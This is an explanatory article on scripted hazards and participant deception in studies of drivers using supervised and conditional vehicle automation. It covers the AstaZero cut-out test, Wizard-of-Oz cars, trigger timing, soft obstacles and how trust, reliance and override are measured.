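# Scripted hazards and deception in tests of how drivers use automated vehicles

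## Why automated cars are tested with scripted hazards

A scripted hazard is a dangerous road event whose place, timing and form experimenters fix in advance. Researchers use these events to find out whether people in automated cars leave the driving to the automation or override it by steering or braking. The driver does not know that the hazard is coming. Some studies also leave the driver with a false belief about what the car can do, who is driving it or what the study is about.

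One such test took place at AstaZero, a proving ground near Gothenburg in Sweden. The drivers were Volvo Cars employees whose work had nothing to do with automated driving. Each rode in a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and kept its distance behind another XC90 at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic. Before setting off, the drivers learned that the system had limits, that they might need to respond to a pothole or an object in the lane, and that they were still responsible for watching the road. After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a rubbish bag or, in some runs, an inflatable dummy car about three seconds ahead. An attentive driver could have glimpsed the object from a crest several seconds earlier. The XC90 gave no warning and kept driving towards it.

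Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, report that 21 of the 76 people who took this drive hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, so looking away at the wrong moment can't explain the crashes. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and none of them braked. The car wasn't really automated, because a person in the back seat was driving it with a steering wheel and pedals that the participant could not see.

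### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The tests described here concern Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 (supervised automation), the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system drives unsupervised under set conditions but may issue a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control.

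Supervised and conditional automation differ more in the driver's responsibility than in their technology. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis on how drivers respond after a stretch of automated driving, describes the supervising driver as fully responsible at every moment, however much of the work the car does. With conditional automation, the driver may look away and play a game on a tablet, and is not responsible for safe driving until they take over, when they become fully responsible. Draft United Nations rules of the time also gave this driver a backup that a supervising driver lacks. If the driver ignored the signal to take over, the car would start a manoeuvre to reduce the danger, though no sooner than ten seconds after the signal.

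As of early December 2026, carmakers are putting much of their effort into supervised automation. EU member states may vote on Tesla's system on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Tesla used to call the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators were uneasy about the old name, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. Faisal adds that the Netherlands gave preliminary approval in April and that nearly a dozen countries have followed. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), published on 4 December. In the United States, Mercedes-Benz is opening early access to MB.Drive Assist Pro in some Californian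 cities this month, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The industry often calls such products "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". The plus signs indicate more capable driving, but the driver remains fully as responsible as at Level 2.

Conditional automation has done worse this year. BMW used to charge €6,000 for a system that let the driver of a 7 Series attend to something else on motorways at speeds of up to 60 km/h. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW was dropping it, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Analysts at S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to remove its equivalent, which worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany, from two models this year. The decline may be temporary. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto. Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit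 in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reported that Volkswagen has begun testing conditional automation in China and plans deliveries for 2027. For now, someone who buys an automated car will probably be in the same position as the drivers at AstaZero. The car does nearly all the driving, and it may give no signal when it meets something it can't handle.

### The ironies of automation

Supervised automation needs a driver because its makers know it can't handle some situations. The sensors may not detect an object in the lane, or the steering may lack the force for a tight bend. Pipkorn's thesis also lists cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, as a known difficulty for the systems then on sale. In all these situations the car is working as designed, and the design relies on a human to handle what the automation can't.

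Well before any such car existed, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this assumption is shaky. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to watch, and to take over when something goes wrong.

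People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it, and they get worse as the automation gets better. Manual skill fades without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to do and when, so a once experienced operator who has spent months watching may take over as a beginner. But a plant that needs a human to step in is usually in an abnormal state, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Someone who must take over in a hurry also has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing, whereas operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to do so. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making the operator write a log doesn't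 help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, who ran the AstaZero tests, applies the argument to cars almost unchanged: the better the automation, the less attention drivers pay to traffic and to the system, and the less able they are to resume control. Drivers don't forget how to steer in thirty minutes, so fading skill can't explain the crashes at AstaZero, although it might matter for someone who has let the car drive for years. The vigilance argument looks stronger, but vigilance has to mean more than where drivers look, because those who crashed were looking straight at the bag. Research on cars has also produced mixed results. Pipkorn's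 thesis cites a simulator study in which drivers responded worse when the car steered as well as controlling its speed, and others in which the additional automation made little or no difference.

There are many anecdotes from real roads. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* recounts that in 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the backup driver was watching television on a phone. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that this September a US congressman asked the national road-safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. Forty-three sleeping drivers are alarming, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many drivers stayed awake.

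Bainbridge also held that where a process can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs, and that if this isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude supervised automation from any road where an obstacle can appear three seconds ahead, which is probably too harsh. A plant operator has to diagnose a fault from instruments, whereas a driver only has to see a bag and steer round it, and 55 of the 76 drivers at AstaZero did so. But 21 did not, and the difficulty of the task alone does not excuse them in law. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* objects that supervising for long periods damages a driver's ability to respond, partly because minds wander on monotonous drives, so any judgement of fault should consider what the driver was still able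 to do. Such a judgement requires measuring how well drivers can respond after long periods of supervision.

### Why researchers stage the danger

Researchers put cameras in people's own cars to record how they use automation. The behaviour is as natural as possible, but hazards can take a long time to occur. Pipkorn's thesis describes cut-outs as common in everyday traffic, but critical ones as rare enough to surprise people. Even if a driver met one critical cut-out a year with the automation switched on, recording 76 would take 76 years of driving. The speed, gap, obstacle, weather and driver's state would also vary, making it hard to tell which of them mattered. At AstaZero, 76 half-hour drives took 38 hours, and each ended with the same manoeuvre at about the same distance.

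Researchers script hazards mainly so that every driver faces the same one. This let the Volvo team compare 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel with 30 who did not, while holding nearly everything else constant. In ordinary traffic, drivers who keep their hands on the wheel may well be more careful anyway, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of holding the wheel.

Staging a hazard is also safer, because the experimenters choose what the driver can hit. A real obstacle on a real road endangers the driver and anyone nearby, and it would be hard to defend a researcher who knowingly let a driver continue towards one. At AstaZero, the obstacles were soft, a robot drove the only other vehicle, and a safety driver sat in the back seat.

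### Simulator, test track and hidden driver

Experimenters can stage almost anything in a driving simulator, including hazards that would be too dangerous to test with real oncoming traffic. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 people in a simulated car whose supervised steering reached its limit in a bend. All of them drifted into the oncoming lane. Much of what researchers know about drivers and automation comes from simulators because they are safe and convenient. But drivers know that a simulated crash hurts nobody. According to Pipkorn's summary of the earlier literature, simulators tend to get the direction of a difference between two conditions right, but not the actual values, so a reaction time measured in one shouldn't be used directly in a safety standard.

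On a test track, the driver feels real forces in a real car and has a real view through the windscreen, and experimenters can still repeat a hazard with some precision. The track also limits how dangerous the hazard can be. The drivers at AstaZero knew they were in a study, had a test leader behind them and met no other traffic, all of which might have made them more careful or more trusting than usual.

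The third arrangement is the Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, which researchers use on tracks and public roads. It seems to drive itself, but a hidden or disguised person drives it. Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, in *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (2016), gave the practical reasons for using one. Highly automated test cars were rare, independent researchers had little access to them, and building a working prototype took a long time. A human driver can stand in for a system that doesn't exist yet. Participants usually believe that the automation is real, though in some studies the researchers tell them that a person is driving.

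The shortage of cars is a weaker reason to simulate supervised automation now than it was in 2016, since anyone can buy a car that has it. Control is still a good reason, because an experimenter can't be sure how a production car will respond to a rubbish bag, or whether it will respond the same way after next month's software update. A person simulating the automation from the back seat can be relied on not to respond.

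Researchers using the Wizard of Oz method cannot stage hazards on public roads. *Wizard of Oz design for testing automated driving on public roads* (Streubel, 2020) describes a study in which thirty Volvo employees travelled round Gothenburg's city motorway in a Wizard of Oz car. The researchers could study attention, trust, texting and ordinary takeovers in real traffic, but not responses to staged hazards, because Streubel's rule was that safety-critical events belong on test tracks.

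Researchers may not stage the hazard in the setting with the most realistic traffic, and drivers can recognise the settings that allow it as tests. Pipkorn and colleagues doubted that anyone could make their test more realistic without running into the ethics of exposing people to a crash. One way round the problem is to change what the driver believes without changing the danger, as tests with a hidden driver do. It is still an open question whether those 21 people would have sat and watched the bag approach on their own way home, with nobody in the back seat, and how far researchers may mislead people to find out.

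## How a scripted hazard is built

At AstaZero, researchers chose to make the rubbish bag appear about three seconds ahead of the car. Choices like this strongly affect how many people crash. In 2015, University of Iowa researchers published an unusually full account of how they made such choices when building 18 pedestrian hazards for the National Advanced Driving Simulator, a car body inside a moving dome with the road projected all the way round it. Their participants drove by hand because the aim was to improve systems that warn drivers about pedestrians or brake for them. Building the same hazards for an automated car would involve much the same steps.

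### From crash records to a script

The Iowa team began with American crash statistics. In 64% of pedestrian deaths, a car going straight hit someone crossing in front of it, so the team left out turning cars. In 16 of the 18 scenarios a pedestrian crossed the road at right angles in daylight, and in the other two someone walked along the shoulder at night.

Crash records don't supply most of the details a script needs. To stop drivers from learning a pattern, the team had half the pedestrians cross from the left and half from the right, half at intersections and half between them. Half walked, at 1.21 m/s, and half ran, at 1.86 m/s. The team took these speeds from observations at real crossings. They are slightly faster than the walking paces used to time pedestrian signals, and the team preferred faster pedestrians because they give the driver less time to react. The team also placed something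 eye-catching near each event, such as an emergency vehicle, an animal or a group of people talking, to draw the driver's gaze towards the pedestrian or away from them.

This balance makes conditions easier to compare, but the set of scenarios no longer resembles real traffic. Most pedestrian injuries happen at intersections, whereas half of the Iowa crossings took place elsewhere. An average crash rate over all 18 events would therefore not estimate the risk on any actual road.

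### The trigger

The Iowa simulator started the pedestrian moving when the car's time to arrival fell to a value the team had chosen. Time to arrival is the car's distance from the point where car and pedestrian would meet, divided by its current speed. Drivers reach that point at different times and speeds, so a pedestrian who set off at a fixed time would not meet most of them. The chosen values ranged from 3.5 to 11 s, depending on the layout of the road.

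Suppose a walker starts 5 m from the meeting point. At 1.21 m/s they need 4.1 s to get there, so they should set off when the car is 4.1 s away. That is 57 m for a car doing 50 km/h and 46 m for one doing 40 km/h. If the trigger were a fixed line 57 m out, the slower driver would have about a second more than the faster one before reaching the meeting point.

A pedestrian may start walking well before the driver can see them, for example behind a building. The Iowa team wanted each pedestrian to be visible for 3 to 5 s before the meeting point, which took many pilot runs to get right. The animated figures copied recordings of real people, so they needed a moment to reach walking speed. At some locations the team had to move the starting point or change the walking speed.

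The calculation also assumes that the driver will hold their speed. Someone who slows down after the pedestrian has started will arrive late, perhaps when the pedestrian has already crossed. So a cautious driver may get an easier hazard than a careless one, even without noticing the pedestrian. The Iowa simulator limited this problem by sounding a warning whenever drivers strayed more than 5 mph from the speed limit. An automated car reduces it further because the car keeps to its set speed until the driver overrides it.

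On a test track, a light barrier can also trigger the hazard. Jurecki, Stańczyk and Jaśkiewicz (2014), in *Driver's Reaction Time in a Simulated, Complex Road Incident*, had drivers approach a mock crossroads at 40, 50 or 60 km/h. When the car reached a reflector by the track, a photocell released a dummy pedestrian and a dummy car from behind screens. The team placed the reflector 10 to 50 m from the obstacles to produce ten times to collision, from 0.6 to 3.0 s.

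### How long the driver can see the hazard

A driver who sees an obstacle uses up some distance reacting and some more braking. If the car travels at speed v, the driver reacts in time t and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, then stopping takes a distance of vt + v²/2a. An obstacle that comes into view T seconds ahead is vT metres away. Setting the two equal and dividing by v gives the shortest visible time in which the driver can stop:

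T = t + v/2a

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², T is about 2.5 s. If the designer allows 4 s, the obstacle appears 56 m away and the car stops about 21 m short of it. If the designer allows 2 s, the obstacle appears 28 m away, and a driver who reacts just as quickly covers 21 m before braking and hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

Braking takes up about one second of T in this example, leaving the rest for reacting. With 4 s of visibility, drivers can take 3 s to react and still stop, which nearly any attentive person can manage. With 2 s, they must react within 1 s, and many won't. A designer can therefore get a high or low crash rate from the same drivers by moving the trigger, so readers can't interpret a crash rate without knowing how long the hazard was visible and how fast the car was going.

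The formula can also be used to check what researchers say about their own hazards. At 70 km/h it gives 2.9 s, so a driver at AstaZero who only braked had almost no margin, although steering was also possible. At 55 mph (89 km/h), the highest speed limit in the Iowa scenarios, it gives about 3.3 s, so by this calculation most of those hazards were avoidable. The team nevertheless told participants afterwards that the crashes had been unavoidable, because it didn't want them to feel bad about hitting a pedestrian.

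The reaction time is the weakest part of the calculation. Jurecki and colleagues found that drivers took longer to react when they had more time, although accident investigators like to have a single figure. The average time before they pressed the brake rose from about 0.65 s in the most urgent runs to as much as 1.2 s in the least urgent. For an obstacle 2 s away, the results imply about 0.9 s. Using that figure in the example above changes the outcome from a crash at 35 km/h to a stop with about 1.5 m to spare. The 30 drivers were all aged 22 to 25 and made the run many times, so they were probably quicker than drivers who don't expect a hazard. A reaction time from one scenario also shouldn't be used to set the timing of another. The same team had earlier tested drivers with a pedestrian alone, and was surprised that adding the dummy car made reactions much faster.

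A driver can also avoid a collision by slowing enough for the pedestrian to get out of the way. *Driver Response Time to Midblock Crossing Pedestrians* explains that investigators of real collisions consider this possibility. It matters when the driver can brake for a while, but in the 2 s example, braking delays the car by less than a tenth of a second, in which a walking pedestrian covers about 10 cm.

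Some experimental evidence supports putting so much weight on timing. Dozza, Boda and colleagues (2020), in *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?*, varied seven features of a crossing in a simple simulator with 94 volunteers. Two values for each feature gave 128 possible combinations. The researchers ran 32 of these, chosen so that they could still estimate the effect of each feature, though not every interaction between features. Drivers' responses depended mainly on when the pedestrian would arrive and how long the pedestrian had been visible. The pedestrian's size (adult or child), the presence of a zebra crossing and the width of the lane made no significant difference.

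Every pedestrian in that experiment was visible for at least 4 s, which the team chose so that nobody would have to brake in a panic. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary driving than about emergencies. Pedestrians from the far side had more road to cross, so drivers could see them for 8 s, compared with 4 s for those from the near side. If drivers responded differently to the two sides, the cause might be the difference in visible time.

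Researchers can learn more from a crash rate if they also test the same hazard on people driving by hand. Wiggerich did this for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. Each of 39 people in a Tesla Model 3 followed another car round a track at up to 60 km/h for half an hour, until the lead car swerved to reveal a stationary target. Three of the 20 people using Tesla's Autopilot hit the target, and none of the 19 driving by hand did. The hazard was evidently avoidable, which researchers could not have established from the Autopilot group's crash rate alone.

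With so few crashes, the difference could be chance (p = 0.079). The average driver using Autopilot also came within 1.3 s of a collision, compared with 3.8 s for the average manual driver, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance. But I would not attribute all of it to inattention, or even to automation, because Autopilot followed the lead car at its closest setting, while the manual drivers kept whatever distance they usually would. Drivers who stayed farther back had more time once the lead car swerved, so the two groups may not have faced quite the same hazard.

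### Hiding the hazard

Eighteen pedestrians stepping into the road would have made drivers suspicious, so the Iowa team added ten distractor events, which looked like the start of a hazard but did not develop into one. In one, a group of children stood on the pavement outside a school and nobody crossed. Others involved cyclists at the side of the road or a car in front braking suddenly. Many other pedestrians stayed on the pavement. The drive lasted 35 to 40 minutes, with an event every two or three minutes. It was continuous because stopping and restarting would have reminded people that they were in a simulator.

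The disguise seems to have worked, since most of the first 48 participants said they had not realised that the study was about pedestrians. But most also said they had driven more defensively than usual because of all the "crazy drivers". Even when distractors hide which danger the researchers care about, drivers can still tell that the road is dangerous. The realistic town route's 19 right-angle turns and frequent stops also made about 20% of participants sick, compared with fewer than 5% in most studies in that simulator.

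Tests of supervised automation usually need the opposite approach, because they examine how people respond after a long period in which nothing goes wrong. Distractors every few minutes would keep the driver alert and spoil the test, and half an hour of dull driving hides the hazard well enough. Bundeswehr University Munich's *Sudden Obstacles* describes a compact version. Participants hear a cover story about the purpose of the experiment, then drive past a trailer repeatedly until they no longer expect anything to happen there. A cube then drops from the trailer into the car's path.

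### Soft cars and foam pedestrians

On a test track, the obstacle must be something a driver can hit at speed without getting hurt. Balloon cars made of thick film have the shape and size of a real car. Bundeswehr University Munich's *Crashmatic* uses a foam car that starts behind a parked vehicle, moves into the road when a light barrier triggers it, and folds back if the participant hits it. Even soft obstacles do damage if enough people hit them. Jurecki and colleagues expected so many collisions that they replaced their test car's bumper with a frame of steel tubing.

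A moving obstacle is harder to make safe. In *EVITA*, Hoffmann and Winner describe a device from the Technical University of Darmstadt that prevents the collision. The participant follows a 180 kg trailer fitted with the rear of a Mercedes A-Class to look like a real car. Only a cable connects it to the tow car. An operator gives the participant something to read and, once they look away, makes the trailer brake at up to 9 m/s² while the tow car drives on and the cable unwinds from a winch. A radar on the trailer measures how close the participant is. Shortly before impact, sometimes less than a second before, the winch locks and the cable pulls the trailer clear. If the gap still falls to 0.7 s, the participant's car brakes automatically.

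Nobody ever hits the trailer, so there is no crash rate, and Hoffmann and Winner instead measured how much the driver had slowed by the moment the collision would have happened. This gives a figure for every participant instead of a yes or no, and it can distinguish a near miss from a comfortable stop. About 250 people had driven behind the trailer by then, and neither their driving nor their questionnaire answers suggested that it had disturbed them before the hazard occurred.

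In a cut-out, the experimenters also have to control the car in front. At AstaZero, a robot drove it. Wiggerich's team used a professional driver who had practised swerving about 15 m, or roughly a second, before the target. A person's timing will vary more than a robot's, and at 60 km/h an error of 0.2 s moves the swerve by more than 3 m. The target must also stay out of sight until the swerve. Wiggerich's team kept theirs in a tent beside the track for the first 14 laps, and a third experimenter then put it in the lane.

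Much of the equipment on sale was designed to test whether a car's sensors detect an obstacle, not to test drivers. The international standards body ISO specifies the size, shape, movement, radar reflection and heat output of dummies representing a walking man and a running child of six or seven (ISO, 2018). It does something similar for dummy cars and the moving platforms that carry them (ISO, 2021), and for a stationary infant and toddler (ISO, 2025). *Evaluation of pedestrian targets for use in AEB testing* compared early pedestrian dummies for emergency-braking tests, and used 16 vehicles to see which dummies their sensors could detect.

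A dummy that radar detects as a pedestrian may still look fake to a person, because people are very good at noticing movement, especially at the edge of their vision, and dummies tend to move badly. Those that hang from an overhead track can only go in a straight line, and those on platforms need flat ground and often fail at a kerb, as Electronic Design's *MESSRING test system focuses on pedestrian protection* points out. This was one reason the Iowa team preferred a simulator, where the figures could walk like people. Even these figures kept a constant speed and direction once they set off, whereas real pedestrians stumble, drop things, turn back or break into a run.

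A driver who spots a foam figure early may brake sooner because it looks odd, or may react less because it is only foam, so it's hard to say which way the figure biases the results. A rubbish bag avoids this problem because it looks the same on a test track as on a road. When a hidden person drives the car, as at AstaZero, no sensor has to recognise the obstacle, so the researchers can choose it entirely for its effect on the participant.

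### Four kinds of hazard

The car's response to the hazard matters as well as the hazard's timing, because it can determine whether the driver's braking prevents a crash or is a mistake.

In an *announced* hazard, the car issues a takeover request and the driver has to respond. The designer chooses the obstacle and the time budget, which is how long the driver has to respond. In *Testing Scenarios for Human Factors Research in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, Gold, Naujoks and colleagues (2017) sort such scenarios by urgency, predictability, criticality and the complexity of the required response. For example, a blocked lane with a free lane beside it requires more of the driver than a gentle slowdown, even with the same time budget.

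In an *unannounced* hazard, the driver has to act but the car doesn't tell them to, as in the cut-out that Pipkorn and colleagues staged. The category can be less clear with production cars. Wiggerich's Tesla would sound a collision warning and start emergency braking if the driver left it too late. I would still call that hazard unannounced, because the warning came too late for the driver to avoid a crash and the braking wasn't enough to prevent one.

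Whether the car warns of a hazard is separate from whether the car is faulty. Hock, Kraus and colleagues, in *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, advise researchers to explain to participants the difference between a system boundary, which the car reliably detects, and a malfunction, such as a failing sensor. That distinction works for a car that prompts the driver to take over at the end of a motorway. It doesn't cover the bag at AstaZero, a declared limitation that the car did not detect. The drivers had heard that such objects might be a problem, and nothing had broken, but they got no signal.

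Some hazards are real, but the car handles them correctly, so the driver should not intervene. *Do you trust me?* (2023), from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and Ford, describes a test in which a car in conditional automation came upon a cardboard box at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A person in the back seat was actually driving, and either braked or swerved round the box. Only 2 of the 34 participants whose behaviour the team could analyse intervened. The paper cites a simulator study in which 15.7 to 25.5% of drivers intervened when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in.

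The designers' choices could account for much of that gap. The Virginia car began to respond 78 m from the box and braked at about 0.3 g, less than half as hard as in the worked example, so the event never looked much like an emergency. The participants also knew that a second driver behind them could take control if necessary. Those who left the car alone may have trusted either the automation or the second driver.

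Finally, a hazard may be only *apparent*. Examples are the Iowa distractors and a car that brakes for something harmless. In *Aktive Gefahrenbremsungen* ("active emergency braking"), Fecher, Hoffmann and colleagues used the Darmstadt trailer to compare justified braking with false alarms. For the false alarms, they put a foam car beside the track to give the system an apparent reason to brake. Most people in passenger cars recognised the mistake and did not brake themselves. Truck drivers were more likely to brake too. Nine out of ten pressed the pedal when the truck braked fully to a standstill, but only three out of six did when it braked partially and then released. Drivers also looked around more during false alarms than in the real emergencies, apparently to find out what the vehicle was braking for.

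## Trust, reliance and override as separate measurements

The truck drivers who braked while their truck was already braking by itself may have distrusted the automation or acted out of habit, and the pedal data can't show which. Inaction is just as hard to interpret, because a driver who does nothing may trust the car or may not have noticed the hazard.

### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, such as an automated car, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance and override are behaviours. A driver relies on the automation by leaving the driving to it, and overrides it by steering or braking against it or before it has acted.

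Lee and See connect trust, an attitude, to reliance, a behaviour, with a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Workload, self-confidence and a poor grasp of the situation can change what people do, whatever they think of the automation. Someone may trust a system and still not use it because they have no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit.

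A driver who distrusts the automation may fail to override it because they are looking at a phone when the hazard appears. One who trusts it completely may still brake by reflex when a box appears in front of them. A driver may also rely on automation they distrust because an experimenter has asked them to. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible and to switch it off only if they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. Under that instruction, how long the automation was on would be a poor measure of trust.

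Reliance also comes in degrees. A driver who lets the car steer but keeps watching the road relies on the car for control but not for spotting hazards. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, therefore measured reliance by both how often drivers took over and how much they watched the road.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Trust can also be too coarse, so that it hardly changes when the automation gets much better or worse. It can also be too general. For example, a driver who has seen the car keep its lane for half an hour may assume that it will also stop for a rubbish bag.

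The corresponding faults in behaviour are misuse and disuse, which Parasuraman and Riley discussed in a 1997 review of how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

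Drivers can misuse automation without overtrusting it. A driver who never noticed the bag, for example, relied on the car too much without forming any view of whether it would stop.

### Four possible outcomes

When a hazard appears, the car either can or can't handle it, and the driver either does or doesn't intervene.

| | Driver intervenes | Driver does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Car cannot handle the hazard** | Necessary override, which may prevent a crash | Misuse, with a crash likely |
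| **Car can handle the hazard** | Unnecessary override, a form of disuse | Appropriate reliance |

The table classifies outcomes, so a driver can get a good result by luck. A driver who is asleep, for example, counts as relying appropriately if the car stops by itself.

A test in which the automation always fails shows only how drivers respond to hazards the car can't handle. Suppose one driver brakes for 95% of hazards regardless of what the car is doing. Another brakes for 95% of the hazards the car can't handle, but only 10% of those it can. Both score 95% in the test. On a road where the car can handle 990 of every 1,000 hazards, both would make nine or ten necessary interventions, but the first driver would also make about 940 unnecessary ones, compared with 99 for the second. To measure a driver's judgement, researchers need to test both kinds of hazard and compare the braking rates,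 which differ by zero for the first driver and 85 percentage points for the second.

The AstaZero test has this limitation. The 55 drivers who avoided the object may have recognised that the car wasn't going to respond, or they may have been people who would steer around any object. An engineer who only wants to know how many drivers crash when the car does nothing can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone arguing that drivers understand what the car can do.

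How much an unnecessary override matters depends on the driver's role. A supervising driver usually can't know whether the car has detected an obstacle, so braking early is often prudent, even if the car would have stopped anyway. With conditional automation, the driver may disrupt a manoeuvre that the car is already halfway through. *Do you trust me?* cites simulator experiments that required drivers to take over during critical manoeuvres. Some drivers left their lane or hit the obstacle when they interrupted a lane change, and others braked too hard. In another simulator study it cites, more than half the drivers chose to intervene while the car was bringing itself to a safe state.

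### The car that avoided the box

The Virginia test covered the bottom row of the table. Its participants were 18 men and 18 women aged 30 to 75. They first spent about two hours on public roads in a Ford Edge, switching 20 times between manual driving, supervised automation and conditional automation. The researchers told them that in the conditional mode they didn't need to watch the road, hold the wheel or keep their feet near the pedals. At the test track, participants were told that a few laps would let them experience all the manoeuvres the system could perform. This may have led them to expect something unusual and to assume the car would deal with it.

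On the second lap, another car pulled in two seconds ahead. At the cardboard box, either the lead car swerved and the test car braked, stopping about 9 m short of the box, or the lead car braked and the test car swerved into the next lane. The team had usable video of 16 braking runs and 18 swerving runs.

Just before the manoeuvre, 22 of these 34 participants were looking at the road. Most participants then looked towards the hazard. In the braking runs, the share of time they spent looking straight ahead rose from 54% to 83%. In the swerving runs, the share spent looking through the right of the windscreen, towards the box, rose from 6% to 51%. Eleven people reached for the wheel, and eight of them had been watching the road. Including those who already had a hand on the wheel or a foot on the brake, 13 were in a position to intervene. Two intervened, and both had been looking ahead.

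Both drivers switched off the automation with the brake pedal, one 3.0 s after the car began to brake and the other 2.3 s after it began to swerve. The driver in the braking run steered into the next lane before stopping, perhaps copying the lead car. The driver in the swerving run waited until the car had changed lanes before steering, and followed much the same path as the automation did in other runs. Peak forces were also similar to those in the other runs, and the researchers judged both interventions safe. But these were two people on a nearly empty track, and traffic in the next lane would have made the first driver's lane change much riskier.

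The intervention rate is also uncertain, since with two interventions among 34 people the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 20%. That overlaps with the range from the simulator study of hard braking. The researchers report that the car was an average of 1.5 s from the box when the manoeuvre began, but travelling 78 m at 20 m/s takes nearly 4 s, and the car could not have stopped so gently from 30 m away, the distance it would cover in 1.5 s. The event was therefore even milder than their figure implies, so the result is weaker evidence about emergencies.

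*Do you trust me?* concludes that most participants trusted the system, although the researchers did not give them a trust questionnaire. The conclusion rests on earlier studies, including Volvo's, that linked greater trust to slower responses or none. This inference is plausible for participants who watched the box and left the controls alone, since they had seen the hazard and had several seconds to act, but some of them may just have been following instructions.

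### Questionnaires, eyes, hands and pedals

The questionnaire is the only usual measure in which drivers report their trust directly. Their answers depend on the person as well as the car. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Scared to Trust?* that drivers' anxiety before using an automated car, their self-esteem and their belief in their own abilities predicted how much they trusted it afterwards. Information can also change the answers. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), what participants had learned about the risks accounted for about 43% of the variation in their trust ratings. Comparing one person's ratings before and after a hazard is therefore usually safer than comparing two people's ratings.

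The questionnaire also relies on memory, because drivers usually fill it in after the hazard is over. To avoid this, Ebinger and colleagues asked a single question aloud eight times per drive, and drivers answered with a number from 1 to 7. Researchers can't tell from one question why trust changed, and asking it repeatedly may make drivers think about trust more than they otherwise would.

Passengers' physical responses can differ from their trust ratings. Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, took 37 mostly older people for rides at walking pace in a pod that seemed to drive itself. The pod stopped when a man on a phone stepped in front of it. Passengers still gave high trust ratings afterwards, but their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, stayed raised, unlike after a planned stop. They might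 have been too polite to tell the researcher they were worried, or the stop might have startled them even though it gave them good reason to trust the pod.

Eye tracking has the advantage of being continuous. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring, but Ebinger and colleagues cite studies both for and against this link. Gaze also can't show whether drivers understand what they are looking at, as the AstaZero crashes demonstrated. Many cars now warn drivers who look away for too long. Nkusi and colleagues included such warnings, and the share of time drivers spent looking away stayed at around 20% over five drives, even as trust changed. In the group whose car had not asked them to take over, individual glances away from the road seemed to get longer, but the team did not test that trend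 statistically.

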